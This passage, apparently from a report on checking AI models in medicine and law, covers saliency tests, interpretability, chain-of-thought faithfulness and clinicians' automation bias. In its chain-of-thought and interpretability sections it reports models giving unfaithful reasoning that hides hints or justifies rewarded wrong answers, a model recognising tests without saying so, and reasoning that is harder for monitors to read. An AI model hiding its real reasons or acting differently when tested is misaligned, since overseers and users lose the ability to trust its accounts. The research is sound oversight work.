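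The invented sepsis formula from earlier, z = −4 + 1 × (fast pulse) + 3 × (high lactate), is small enough to show how influence scores work. A patient with both signs scored 0.50 and a patient with neither scored 0.02. A doctor might ask how much of that difference came from the high lactate.

The simplest method calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the output S changes when one input xᵢ changes very slightly:

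gradient for input i = ∂S/∂xᵢ

In this formula, the gradient is the input's weight times S × (1 − S). For the patient with both signs, that gives 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 for lactate and 0.25 for pulse. Gradients can mislead because they measure only the effect of tiny changes in an input. If a patient's score were 0.9999, every gradient would be almost zero, even for the input that had raised the score that high.

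A method called integrated gradients avoids this. It starts from a baseline, such as a patient with neither sign, moves in small steps to the actual patient and adds up the effects along the way. Another popular method, SHAP, approximates the Shapley value, a quantity from game theory. Calculating that value exactly requires adding the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change each input makes.

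| Method | Fast pulse | High lactate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.25 | 0.75 | Not meaningful |
| Integrated gradients | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Shapley value | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value divide the 0.48 by which this patient's score exceeds the baseline slightly differently, and neither the patient's data nor the formula shows which division is right. The choice of baseline changes the result more than the choice of method. If the baseline is a patient who already has a fast pulse, the pulse gets no credit and lactate gets all of the remaining 0.45. A doctor who sees "lactate: +0.36" therefore has to know which patient the software is comparing hers with.

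Anyone can check these scores against a simple model's formula, but this is impossible with a large network, where people have often judged the scores by whether they look sensible. For images, the scores usually appear as a saliency map, a picture in which the most influential areas are brightest.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two better tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output, and drew the map again. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflected its learning should change. In the second, they shuffled the labels on the training images, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a method highlights the same parts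 of a CT scan whether the network learned from real diagnoses or random ones, it cannot explain how the network connects scans with diagnoses.

Plain gradients passed both tests, and so did GradCAM, which scores regions using the network's last image-processing layer. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps hardly changed no matter how many layers the researchers scrambled. The maps had looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, which a simple edge detector can do without any training. With integrated gradients, a viewer could still make out the shape of a bird after several rounds of scrambling, although the map no longer matched the original on which areas counted for the answer and which against it.

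Later work made these results harder to apply. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that each contained two objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. A method's result on one kind of image may therefore not hold for another, so a hospital would have to repeat the tests on its own scans. Even then, passing would show only that the map depends on the model, not that the map is correct, since nobody has a correct map to compare it with.

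A faithful map would still show only which parts of the image influenced the answer, not what the network detected there. If the map highlights a shadow on a lung, the doctor can't tell from it whether the network treated the shadow as a tumour or a scar. For a single decision, the map is most useful for suggesting what to test. Someone can cover the highlighted area, run the model again and see whether the answer changes.

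### Concepts inside the network

As a language model processes text, each layer of the network produces long lists of numbers called activations. Each number comes from one neuron, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Encoding concepts in such combinations is called superposition, and it would let a network represent far more concepts than it has neurons.

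A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate the concepts again. It converts the activations x into a much longer list f, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild x from f. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

Here x̂ is the rebuilt version of x. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x, the second penalises using many entries of f, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry of f is called a feature. Researchers infer what a feature represents by collecting the texts in which it is most active and looking for what those texts have in common, so a label such as "pregnancy" is an informed guess.

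In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a related design to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, reached its answers. They trained a substitute with 30 million features to imitate the part of the network that processes each token separately. For a given question, they calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the output word. They then removed the weak connections and manually grouped features with similar meanings. The resulting attribution graph is a diagram in which arrows run from the words of the question, through groups of features, to the answer. Whatever the substitute failed to imitate appears in the graph as an "error node", which nobody can interpret.

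In one medical example, the researchers described a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain on the upper right side of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and mildly raised liver enzymes. They asked the model which one other symptom a doctor should ask about, and it answered "visual disturbances". The answer is sensible because disturbed vision is a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the question never named.

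In the graph, features for the patient's condition activated features for preeclampsia, which activated features for its other symptoms, including the one in the answer. Pregnancy contributed most to the preeclampsia features, followed by blood pressure and then the remaining findings. Weaker arrows led to gallbladder and bile duct disorders, the main alternative diagnosis.

The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers tested it by suppressing the preeclampsia features in the original model. The features for related symptoms became inactive, and the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which is common in gallbladder disease. This is strong evidence that a representation of preeclampsia helped produce the original answer. It is also close to what a doctor would want to know, since she could then object that the model had given too little weight to the liver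 results.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even in those cases, the graph captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. In one example, a 45-year-old man had fatigue, breathlessness and slightly swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. The researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model had compared heart failure with a blocked coronary artery or had only produced a question that often goes with heart trouble.

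The method also takes the network's attention as given. Attention is the mechanism that determines which earlier words affect the current one, so an attribution graph cannot explain why a model drew on one sentence of a letter and not another. A hospital might want that explanation if a model had missed a penicillin allergy. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their medical example does not justify trusting a model's medical answers without a human expert.

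Astral Codex Ten recounts that different teams used sparse autoencoders to map the same model and got different features, and that a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no religious content at all. When researchers used these features for practical work such as detecting lies, simpler methods generally did as well or better. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress.

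A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, and that the team now favours work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months.

Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire thinks the field gave up too soon. In October 2026 he argued that most neurons have one main meaning and that researchers had misread them. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to foxes' faces, cats' faces, the fronts of cars and pool tables. This mix looked arbitrary until Cammarata reinterpreted the neuron as a detector of pointy objects. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now estimates that about 70% have one main meaning, based on a random sample of 500, as reported in Hindustan Times' *AI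 models may not be so opaque after all*. His preliminary estimate for the newer Qwen3-32B is about 90%.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this important work but warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that researchers could ever guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron with an innocent meaning may do something else in combination with others. Nanda's objection matters more to a professional, who could have a description of every neuron in the network and still not know which ones determined the model's answer about her patient.

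The most promising recent tools translate activations into words instead of tracing every step. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, released in July 2026, estimates which words the activity in a middle layer is pushing the model towards, even if the model never writes them. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* describes an experiment in which researchers found the representation of "spider" while Claude worked out how many legs the animal had. When they replaced it with the representation of "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. The readings can be noisy, but *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes an improved version that sorts activations into clusters and largely discards those that give poor readings.

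*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that produces whole descriptions instead of single words. It starts with two copies of the model under study. The first learns to describe a set of activations in ordinary English, and the second learns to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about them.

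A description may be wrong in some details, because nothing in the training directly rewards accuracy or even readability. The researchers found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and they checked their main findings by other methods. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model had recognised a test without writing that it had.

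Lindsey concludes that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. That judgement concerns catching misbehaviour across many conversations, where a monitor can be useful even if it misses some cases. Explaining a single disputed diagnosis is harder, because the doctor has only one description and no easy way to know whether it is faulty. She also needs someone with access to the activations, which for a hosted model means the provider. For several popular open-weight models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained translators.

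### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A professional can read it without special tools, and the text affects the answer because the model produces each new token from everything written so far. But the answer may also depend on things the written steps don't mention.

Lindsey and colleagues found an example of this with an attribution graph. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that a person had got the answer 4 by hand. The model cannot work out that cosine directly, but its written solution gave it as 0.8 and then multiplied it by 5 to reach 4. The graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the hint, getting 0.8 by dividing the suggested answer by 5.

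In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often such omissions happen. They gave a model the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the model switched to the suggested answer, presumably because of the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases on average and DeepSeek R1's in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers without mentioning the hints.

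Tests in 2026 produced higher figures. *Lie to Me* (2026) covered 12 open-weight reasoning models and 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale).

This is not clear evidence that models have become more candid, because DeepSeek R1 was also in the later test and scored 74.8%, nearly twice its 2025 figure. The result seems to depend heavily on which hints researchers use and how they decide what counts as acknowledging one. *Lie to Me* used Claude Sonnet to judge each case, then repeated the count with a two-stage procedure, which raised the average to 82.6%. The figure for one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, rose from 56.9% to 80.2%.

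A professional may also see less than the researchers did. Reasoning models usually write a long working text and then a shorter answer, and some products display only the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the two in 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the model. In 55.4% of them, the working text acknowledged the hint but the answer did not. In another 11.8%, neither did. A lawyer who read only the answers would therefore have missed the hint in about two-thirds of the cases.

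Zaman and Srivastava object to the measure itself in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025). A hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. If a professor's opinion leads a model to an argument it would otherwise have missed, and the model writes out that argument, the text may be a fair account of how it reached the answer. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. They tested three fairly small models, but they make a good point that an account that omits the hint is incomplete, though the steps it does contain may still have mattered.

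Models also give false reasoning when no hints have been planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined solutions to hard mathematics problems in which a model had covered a gap with a plainly illogical step. The researchers then asked the same models, in a fresh conversation, to look for illogical steps in their own solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all 13 solutions with errors confirmed by human checkers, which the researchers take as a sign that the strongest models are aware of such errors. But it also wrongly flagged 40 others in the set of 69, so a user relying on this check would have had to separate the real errors from about three times as many false alarms.

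The newest models may be harder to check this way. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Reading a model's written reasoning can make a checker miss more violations. The UK AI Security Institute had one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, look for violations in records of what another, GPT-6 Astra, had done in a simulation. The checker missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it could also read the full chain of thought. Exame notes that OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of records or explain the increase, and that other researchers have found situations in which reading the chain of thought helped.

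A model's stated reason for an individual answer is worth checking against the facts, but a factor it doesn't mention may still have influenced the answer. Suppose a lawyer asks whether a contract clause is enforceable and mentions which side she represents. The model's explanation may discuss only case law even if her remark changed the answer. She would learn more by asking again without the remark, or with the sides reversed, than by rereading the explanation.

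### Models simple enough to read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should avoid this problem by using models they can read, because the calculation itself is then the explanation. A completely faithful explanation of a black box, she reasons, would be the same as the model, so nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the user will not know which. An explanation that matches the model nine times out of ten will mislead a doctor about one patient in ten.

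Rudin thinks the usual objection to readable models, that they are less accurate, is often untrue when the inputs are a modest number of meaningful facts, such as age or blood pressure. Her best-known evidence concerns COMPAS, the reoffending score that the judge cited when sentencing Eric Loomis. A program called CORELS searched data from Broward County, Florida, and found a short list of rules that predicted whether a person would be arrested again within two years about as accurately as COMPAS did. The rules predicted an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences. They predicted no arrest for everyone else.

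A defendant could read the rules in a minute, check that the court had his age and record right, and argue that it is unfair to hold his age against him. He could not do that with an undisclosed score. But the comparison is limited evidence because neither model predicts arrests very well, so it may show only that complex methods gain little from this kind of data. Arrests also depend partly on where the police choose to look, and making the rules readable does not correct that.

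*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, goes further and questions whether black boxes are ever necessary for high-stakes decisions. It points out that machine learning developed around low-stakes tasks such as online advertising, where a single mistake hardly matters, and that most people who use it never try to build a readable model. As a warning, it describes how Google replaced the US environmental agency's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary black-box model during the 2018 California wildfires.

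Epic's sepsis models don't clearly show that giving up a readable formula improves accuracy. Accuracy rose when decision trees replaced the formula, but the definition of sepsis and the training data changed at the same time. Nobody has published a comparison with a readable formula that used the new definition and data, so the gain may have had little to do with the trees. A hospital could reasonably ask a vendor to make that comparison before accepting a model that nobody can read.

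Rudin's argument is much weaker for images. A list of rules works because each input means something to the reader, whereas the brightness of a single pixel does not. Rudin includes computer vision among the fields where readable models could replace black boxes, and designers have made some progress. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents HiT, an image classifier whose answer is a sum of contributions from separate patches of the image. HiT's maps changed a great deal, as they should, under Adebayo's first test, which scrambles the model's weights. A radiologist could therefore see how much each patch of a scan contributed to the answer, but not how the network turned the pixels in that patch into a number.

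Free text is harder still, because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. "Allergic to penicillin" and "mother allergic to penicillin" share most of their words, and a readable formula that counted words would confuse them. Sometimes a hospital can divide the work so that a large model picks out the facts from a referral letter, a nurse checks them against the letter, and a simple formula calculates the risk. Staff can then read how the risk was calculated, even though nobody can read how the model picked out the facts.

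That arrangement suits decisions that end in a score or a category. It does not help a lawyer draft a contract or a banker summarize a company's accounts, because no short formula could produce either text. They can check the text against its sources, but they have no readable model to use instead of the large one.

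## Do professionals catch more errors when they can see inside?

Rudin's case for readable models assumes that people who can follow a calculation will notice when it goes wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs. The participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a model that gave each feature of an apartment a weight and added up the results.

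In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Two groups saw the formula and its weights, two saw only its predictions, and one had no model. The formula used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight on the screen. Both versions gave the same rounded prediction for nearly every apartment, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model. After ten practice apartments, participants priced twelve more. Each time, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate.

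People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing its predictions, so they had understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than other people followed those of the eight-feature version, whose formula they couldn't see. They would have done better to follow the model more closely, since it was more accurate than they were.

The researchers invented the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, to mislead participants. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so the two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000 to the prediction. Participants who could see the weights had the information they needed to spot this, yet their estimates stayed closer to the inflated figure than those of people who could not see them. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the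 weights were further from the true price than people who saw only the prediction, and people with no model came closest. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, had similar results.

### Trust, agreement and accuracy

Seeing a model's workings can raise people's trust in it without changing what they do. In the first pricing experiment, people who saw the simple formula rated their confidence in its predictions a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than people who had the eight-feature model as a black box. But both groups' own estimates were equally far from their model's predictions.

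A hospital therefore learns little from a survey in which doctors say they like an explanation. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* includes a survey of 97 clinicians who rated heatmaps highly for trust and clarity. It also includes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% when they also had a heatmap. The increase from adding the heatmap was small enough to be due to chance.

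Agreement with a model can also look like accuracy. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations helped participants reach the right answer, but it tested only cases in which the model's advice was correct. Because agreeing was always right, a persuasive but uninformative explanation would have improved accuracy as much as an informative one.

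Even a proper measure of accuracy may not show whether people catch errors. Suppose a model is right in 90 cases out of 100. A doctor who always agrees with it scores 90% and catches none of its ten mistakes. A colleague who catches five of them but overrules the model in eight cases where it was right scores only 87%, despite being the better safeguard against errors. This problem is realistic because models often outperform the people they assist. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. To find out whether people catch errors, researchers have to give them wrong advice and count how often they reject it.

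### Wrong advice with a heatmap

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured it. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms and showed them suggested grades, which they said came from a new AI product that did not in fact exist. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to win the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

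In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether an explanation protects people from such advice. Their 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Everyone diagnosed two patients without AI and six with a model's ratings. For three of the six, the researchers used a model deliberately trained to be biased. Half the participants also got a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

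One biased model rated pneumonia as likely for any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The model's heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density. A clinician who knew how to read them could have seen that the rating was based on bone rather than signs of infection.

| Advice | Change in accuracy from 73.0% alone, without heatmap | With heatmap |
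|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the loss that the biased model caused, but the true effect could be anywhere from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2. The trial gives hospitals no reason to rely on heatmaps against bias, though it doesn't prove them useless. Jabbour thinks clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating for it to help. The participants were not radiologists, and a bright patch over a rib may have meant little to them.

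### Reasoning and sources from language models

Language models can give explanations in words, which should be easier to judge. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked alone. The others received GPT-4's advice as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or as step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

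| Form of advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the control group | How often radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (may be chance) | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% for its first choice | 2.5 points (may be chance) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

(The ranges in the last column separate cases in which GPT-4's explanation was correct from those in which it was also wrong.)

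Radiologists who read the model's reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped them recognise the model's mistakes. Their figures only partly support this. Radiologists who read the reasoning adopted wrong answers less often than those who saw the list of five, but about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. The reasoning seems to have done more to make radiologists accept correct answers, which they did 91% to 94% of the time with the reasoning and 81% to 90% of the time with only a diagnosis.

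GPT-4 was also right in one more of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, which could account for part of the gain. The advantage remained after one statistical adjustment for this. It was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three forms of advice were right or all three were wrong, but that also removed the cases in which the form of advice could matter most.

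The list of five possible diagnoses is the more useful warning, because doctors are trained to think in such lists. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that radiologists assume the list is complete and don't consider a sixth possibility.

Citing sources is another way to let professionals check a model's answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians who treat skin conditions 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an answer from an open-weight model with passages from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported the model's answer and could change their own. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

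The danger arose when the physician had been right and the model was wrong. In these cases, physicians kept their correct answer 23 of 25 times when they thought none of the passages supported the model, but only 8 of 23 times when they thought at least one did. A passage could be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and physicians did not reliably tell the difference.

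These are small numbers, and the physicians rated the passages after seeing the model's answer. Some may have rated a passage generously because the answer had already persuaded them. Chanda and colleagues also had no group that saw the answer without sources, so they cannot say how much of the overall improvement came from the sources and how much from a second look at the question.

The best evidence from law concerns students. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues compared Vincent, a legal tool that draws its answers from legal sources, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview and with no AI. The 127 students each did two tasks under each condition, such as drafting a contract or analysing a complaint (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025). Both tools improved the quality of the work. Students handed in some invented material when they used o1-preview, while with Vincent they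 handed in about as much as they did without AI. This is encouraging for source-linked tools, but the two products also differed in other ways, and the result doesn't show whether the students caught Vincent's inventions or Vincent produced fewer.

### Why seeing more can fail to help

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the apartment. In their third experiment, 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before learning that there was a model. Seeing the model's weights then didn't affect how well they corrected its mistakes, perhaps because they had already noticed the unusual number of bathrooms.

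The fourth experiment tested the idea directly. For two strange apartments, half of its 800 participants saw a message in red saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the message, people who saw the model's weights did worse than people who did not, as before. With it, people corrected the price more, and the difference between the two groups essentially disappeared. The researchers suggest that software should flag unusual cases and hide the model's workings until the user asks to see them. But they knew in advance which apartments were unusual. Real software would have to recognise an unusual patient by itself, and doctors could start to ignore it after false alarms.

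A short warning has worked with doctors as well. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in using AI assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a score and a traffic light showing how far to trust the recommendation. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

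The researchers calculated that warning by averaging ratings from three other language models, so the physicians got a second opinion on the answer, not information from inside ChatGPT. Such a warning may work less well on natural errors than on planted ones, because models that learned from similar text may miss the same errors.

Too much information cannot be the only cause, since a heatmap or a quoted passage is not much to take in. Explanations also persuade, perhaps whether or not the answer is right. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians who rejected a model's reasoning because it was circular or included invented facts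 almost always marked down its final answer too (49 of 50 cases). Judging an answer by its reasoning is sensible if bad reasoning usually means a bad answer, but it does harm when the reasoning reads well and the answer is wrong. With another model in that study, physicians trusted 67 incorrect outputs and distrusted 37 correct ones.

An explanation is more likely to help if the reader can use it to check the answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the output was easy compared with doing the task from scratch. Heatmaps don't make checking easy, because a clinician who sees a highlighted lung still has to diagnose the patient. A quotation can make it easy if the quoted text is enough to settle the question. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026) proposes a tool for court staff, who have to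 confirm that a claimant has met every statutory requirement before the court rules against an absent defendant. For each requirement, the tool would point to the words or table in the filing that satisfy it. A clerk can check in seconds whether the cited page contains a signed contract. In Chanda's study, a physician had to work out whether a textbook passage settled a diagnosis, which is nearly as hard as making the diagnosis.

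Yet people skip even easy checks. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that in April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer whose briefs cited many cases that did not exist. He could have looked each one up without knowing anything about the model.

The evidence that professionals miss errors because they lack time is weaker than many assume. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes an experiment by Bednar and colleagues in which about 100 law students wrote a legal memo without AI and then had 20 minutes to revise it with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many of the memos got modestly worse. The researchers advise lawyers not to use AI when they are tired or working to an artificially tight deadline. This is good advice, but every student had the same 20 minutes, so the experiment could not show that more time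 would have helped. The students' memos also became more alike, and the strongest writers' memos tended to get worse, which could happen however much time they had.

An explanation can also expose a mistake to someone who reads it critically. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, people without medical training interpreted radiology reports. In some tasks where both they and the AI were wrong at first, the AI's explanation of its wrong answer moved them towards the right one. The researchers think the explanation made people reflect on their own reasoning.

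### The user and the expert reviewer

In all these experiments, the user has one case to decide. The physicians in Chanda's study were expected to need 20 to 30 minutes for 16 questions, which is less than two minutes each to answer, read the sources and reconsider. An expert reviewer may need hundreds of hours to read a large program's code once.

The pricing experiments include both kinds of inspector. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw that their own formula put an absurdly high value on an extra bathroom, $350,000, with everything else held constant, and they designed apartments to expose the fault. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. The participants who accepted the inflated price had the same figure on their screens. But they were trying to price the apartment in front of them, whereas the researchers were trying to make the model fail and could invent any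 apartment. In nearly every case a participant saw, the model's price was reasonable.

Users may also assume that someone else has already reviewed the system. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* tested whether physicians learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. The researchers did not tell participants whether the AI had been tested, and thought participants likely assumed it was validated and free of errors, as clinicians often do when a new system arrives on the ward.

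Users cannot detect some faults by examining one case at a time, however carefully they look. Obermeyer's team found racial bias in the care-programme model only by comparing thousands of patients, and a perfect explanation of one patient's score would not have revealed it.

Most of these trials also show someone a wrong answer and test whether they follow it. *Trusting the Tool* distinguishes this from an error of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. When the first Epic sepsis model missed a case, seeing its workings could not have helped a nurse who didn't open the patient's file because no alarm had sounded.

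The trials also don't reproduce ordinary work with a familiar tool. Half of ChatGPT's recommendations in the traffic-light trial contained planted errors, as did 12 of the last 40 suggestions in the mammogram study. People may be less alert to errors when they are much rarer. But a radiologist who has used the same model for a year may have learned where it tends to fail, which nobody can do in half an hour.

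None of these trials compared expert reviewers who had a model's code and data with reviewers who lacked them, so poor results from hurried users are not evidence against giving reviewers access. The case for access rests on individual investigations, such as Matthews and colleagues' study of FST's hidden function.

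## How far can a model be checked without its code?

A hospital, law firm or bank that cannot get a model's code can still give the model cases and check whether its answers are correct, which is called black-box testing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that an informative audit needs at least this much access, because the results show how the actual system behaves and are easy to repeat. The method is the same for a short formula and for a model with billions of weights.

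### Running a black-box test

If a hospital wants a model to list the drug allergies in referral letters, staff first collect letters and establish the right answer for each, for example by having two clinicians read the letter and settle any disagreement. They also need to agree on what counts as an allergy. If the vendor and the hospital use different definitions, they will measure different error rates, as happened with the Epic Sepsis Model.

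The letters should resemble the ones the model will receive, with the same mix of clinics, patients and poor-quality scans. An American standard for DNA-mixture software, ANSI/ASB 018, similarly requires each forensic laboratory to test the software on samples that represent the range of its own casework, as Lemieux (2025), a New Jersey judge, explains in *Findings and Conclusions of the Court*.

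Before the test, the hospital decides what result would make it reject the model, so that it doesn't keep testing until the model passes. Suppose a model that should fail has a 5% chance of passing any one test by luck. If the hospital tests it ten times, each time with new letters, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

The hospital repeats the test whenever the vendor changes the model, its instructions or the software around it. Staff should compare the old and new versions' answers for each letter, since an update that corrects 30 answers but makes 40 others wrong lowers the number of correct answers by only 10. They should also avoid sharing the test letters with the vendor, who could train the model on them, and add new letters from time to time.

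### What a clean result proves

Suppose the model makes no errors in n independent cases. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n

If a model makes no mistakes in 3,000 letters, the upper limit on its error rate is about 0.1%. A model with a higher error rate would have had less than a 5% chance of making no mistakes. A single error would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

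Only cases where an error could occur help to measure how often it does. If 300 of the 3,000 letters mention an allergy and the model misses none, that puts the rate of missed allergies below about 1%. If only 20 letters are handwritten and the model makes no errors on them, its error rate on handwritten letters could still be as high as 14%. The cases must also be independent. If the hospital gives the model 750 letters four times each, it gets 3,000 answers but has tested only 750 letters.

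A test of this size can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault affects one letter in 10,000, the chance that it affects none of the 3,000 is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or 74%. A hospital that handles 100,000 letters a year would see the fault about ten times in that year. Staff would have to test about 30,000 letters beforehand to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Someone who can read the code may need only one test to confirm a fault. Suppose the program around the model drops everything after page 50, and one letter in 10,000 is longer than that. A reviewer who notices the limit in the code can test it with a 51-page letter. A careful tester might try a very long letter without seeing the code, but other faults are harder to guess. Early versions of STRmix used the same random seed for every analysis that started between midnight and 1 a.m., and few testers would have tried that hour without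 reading the code that chose the seed.

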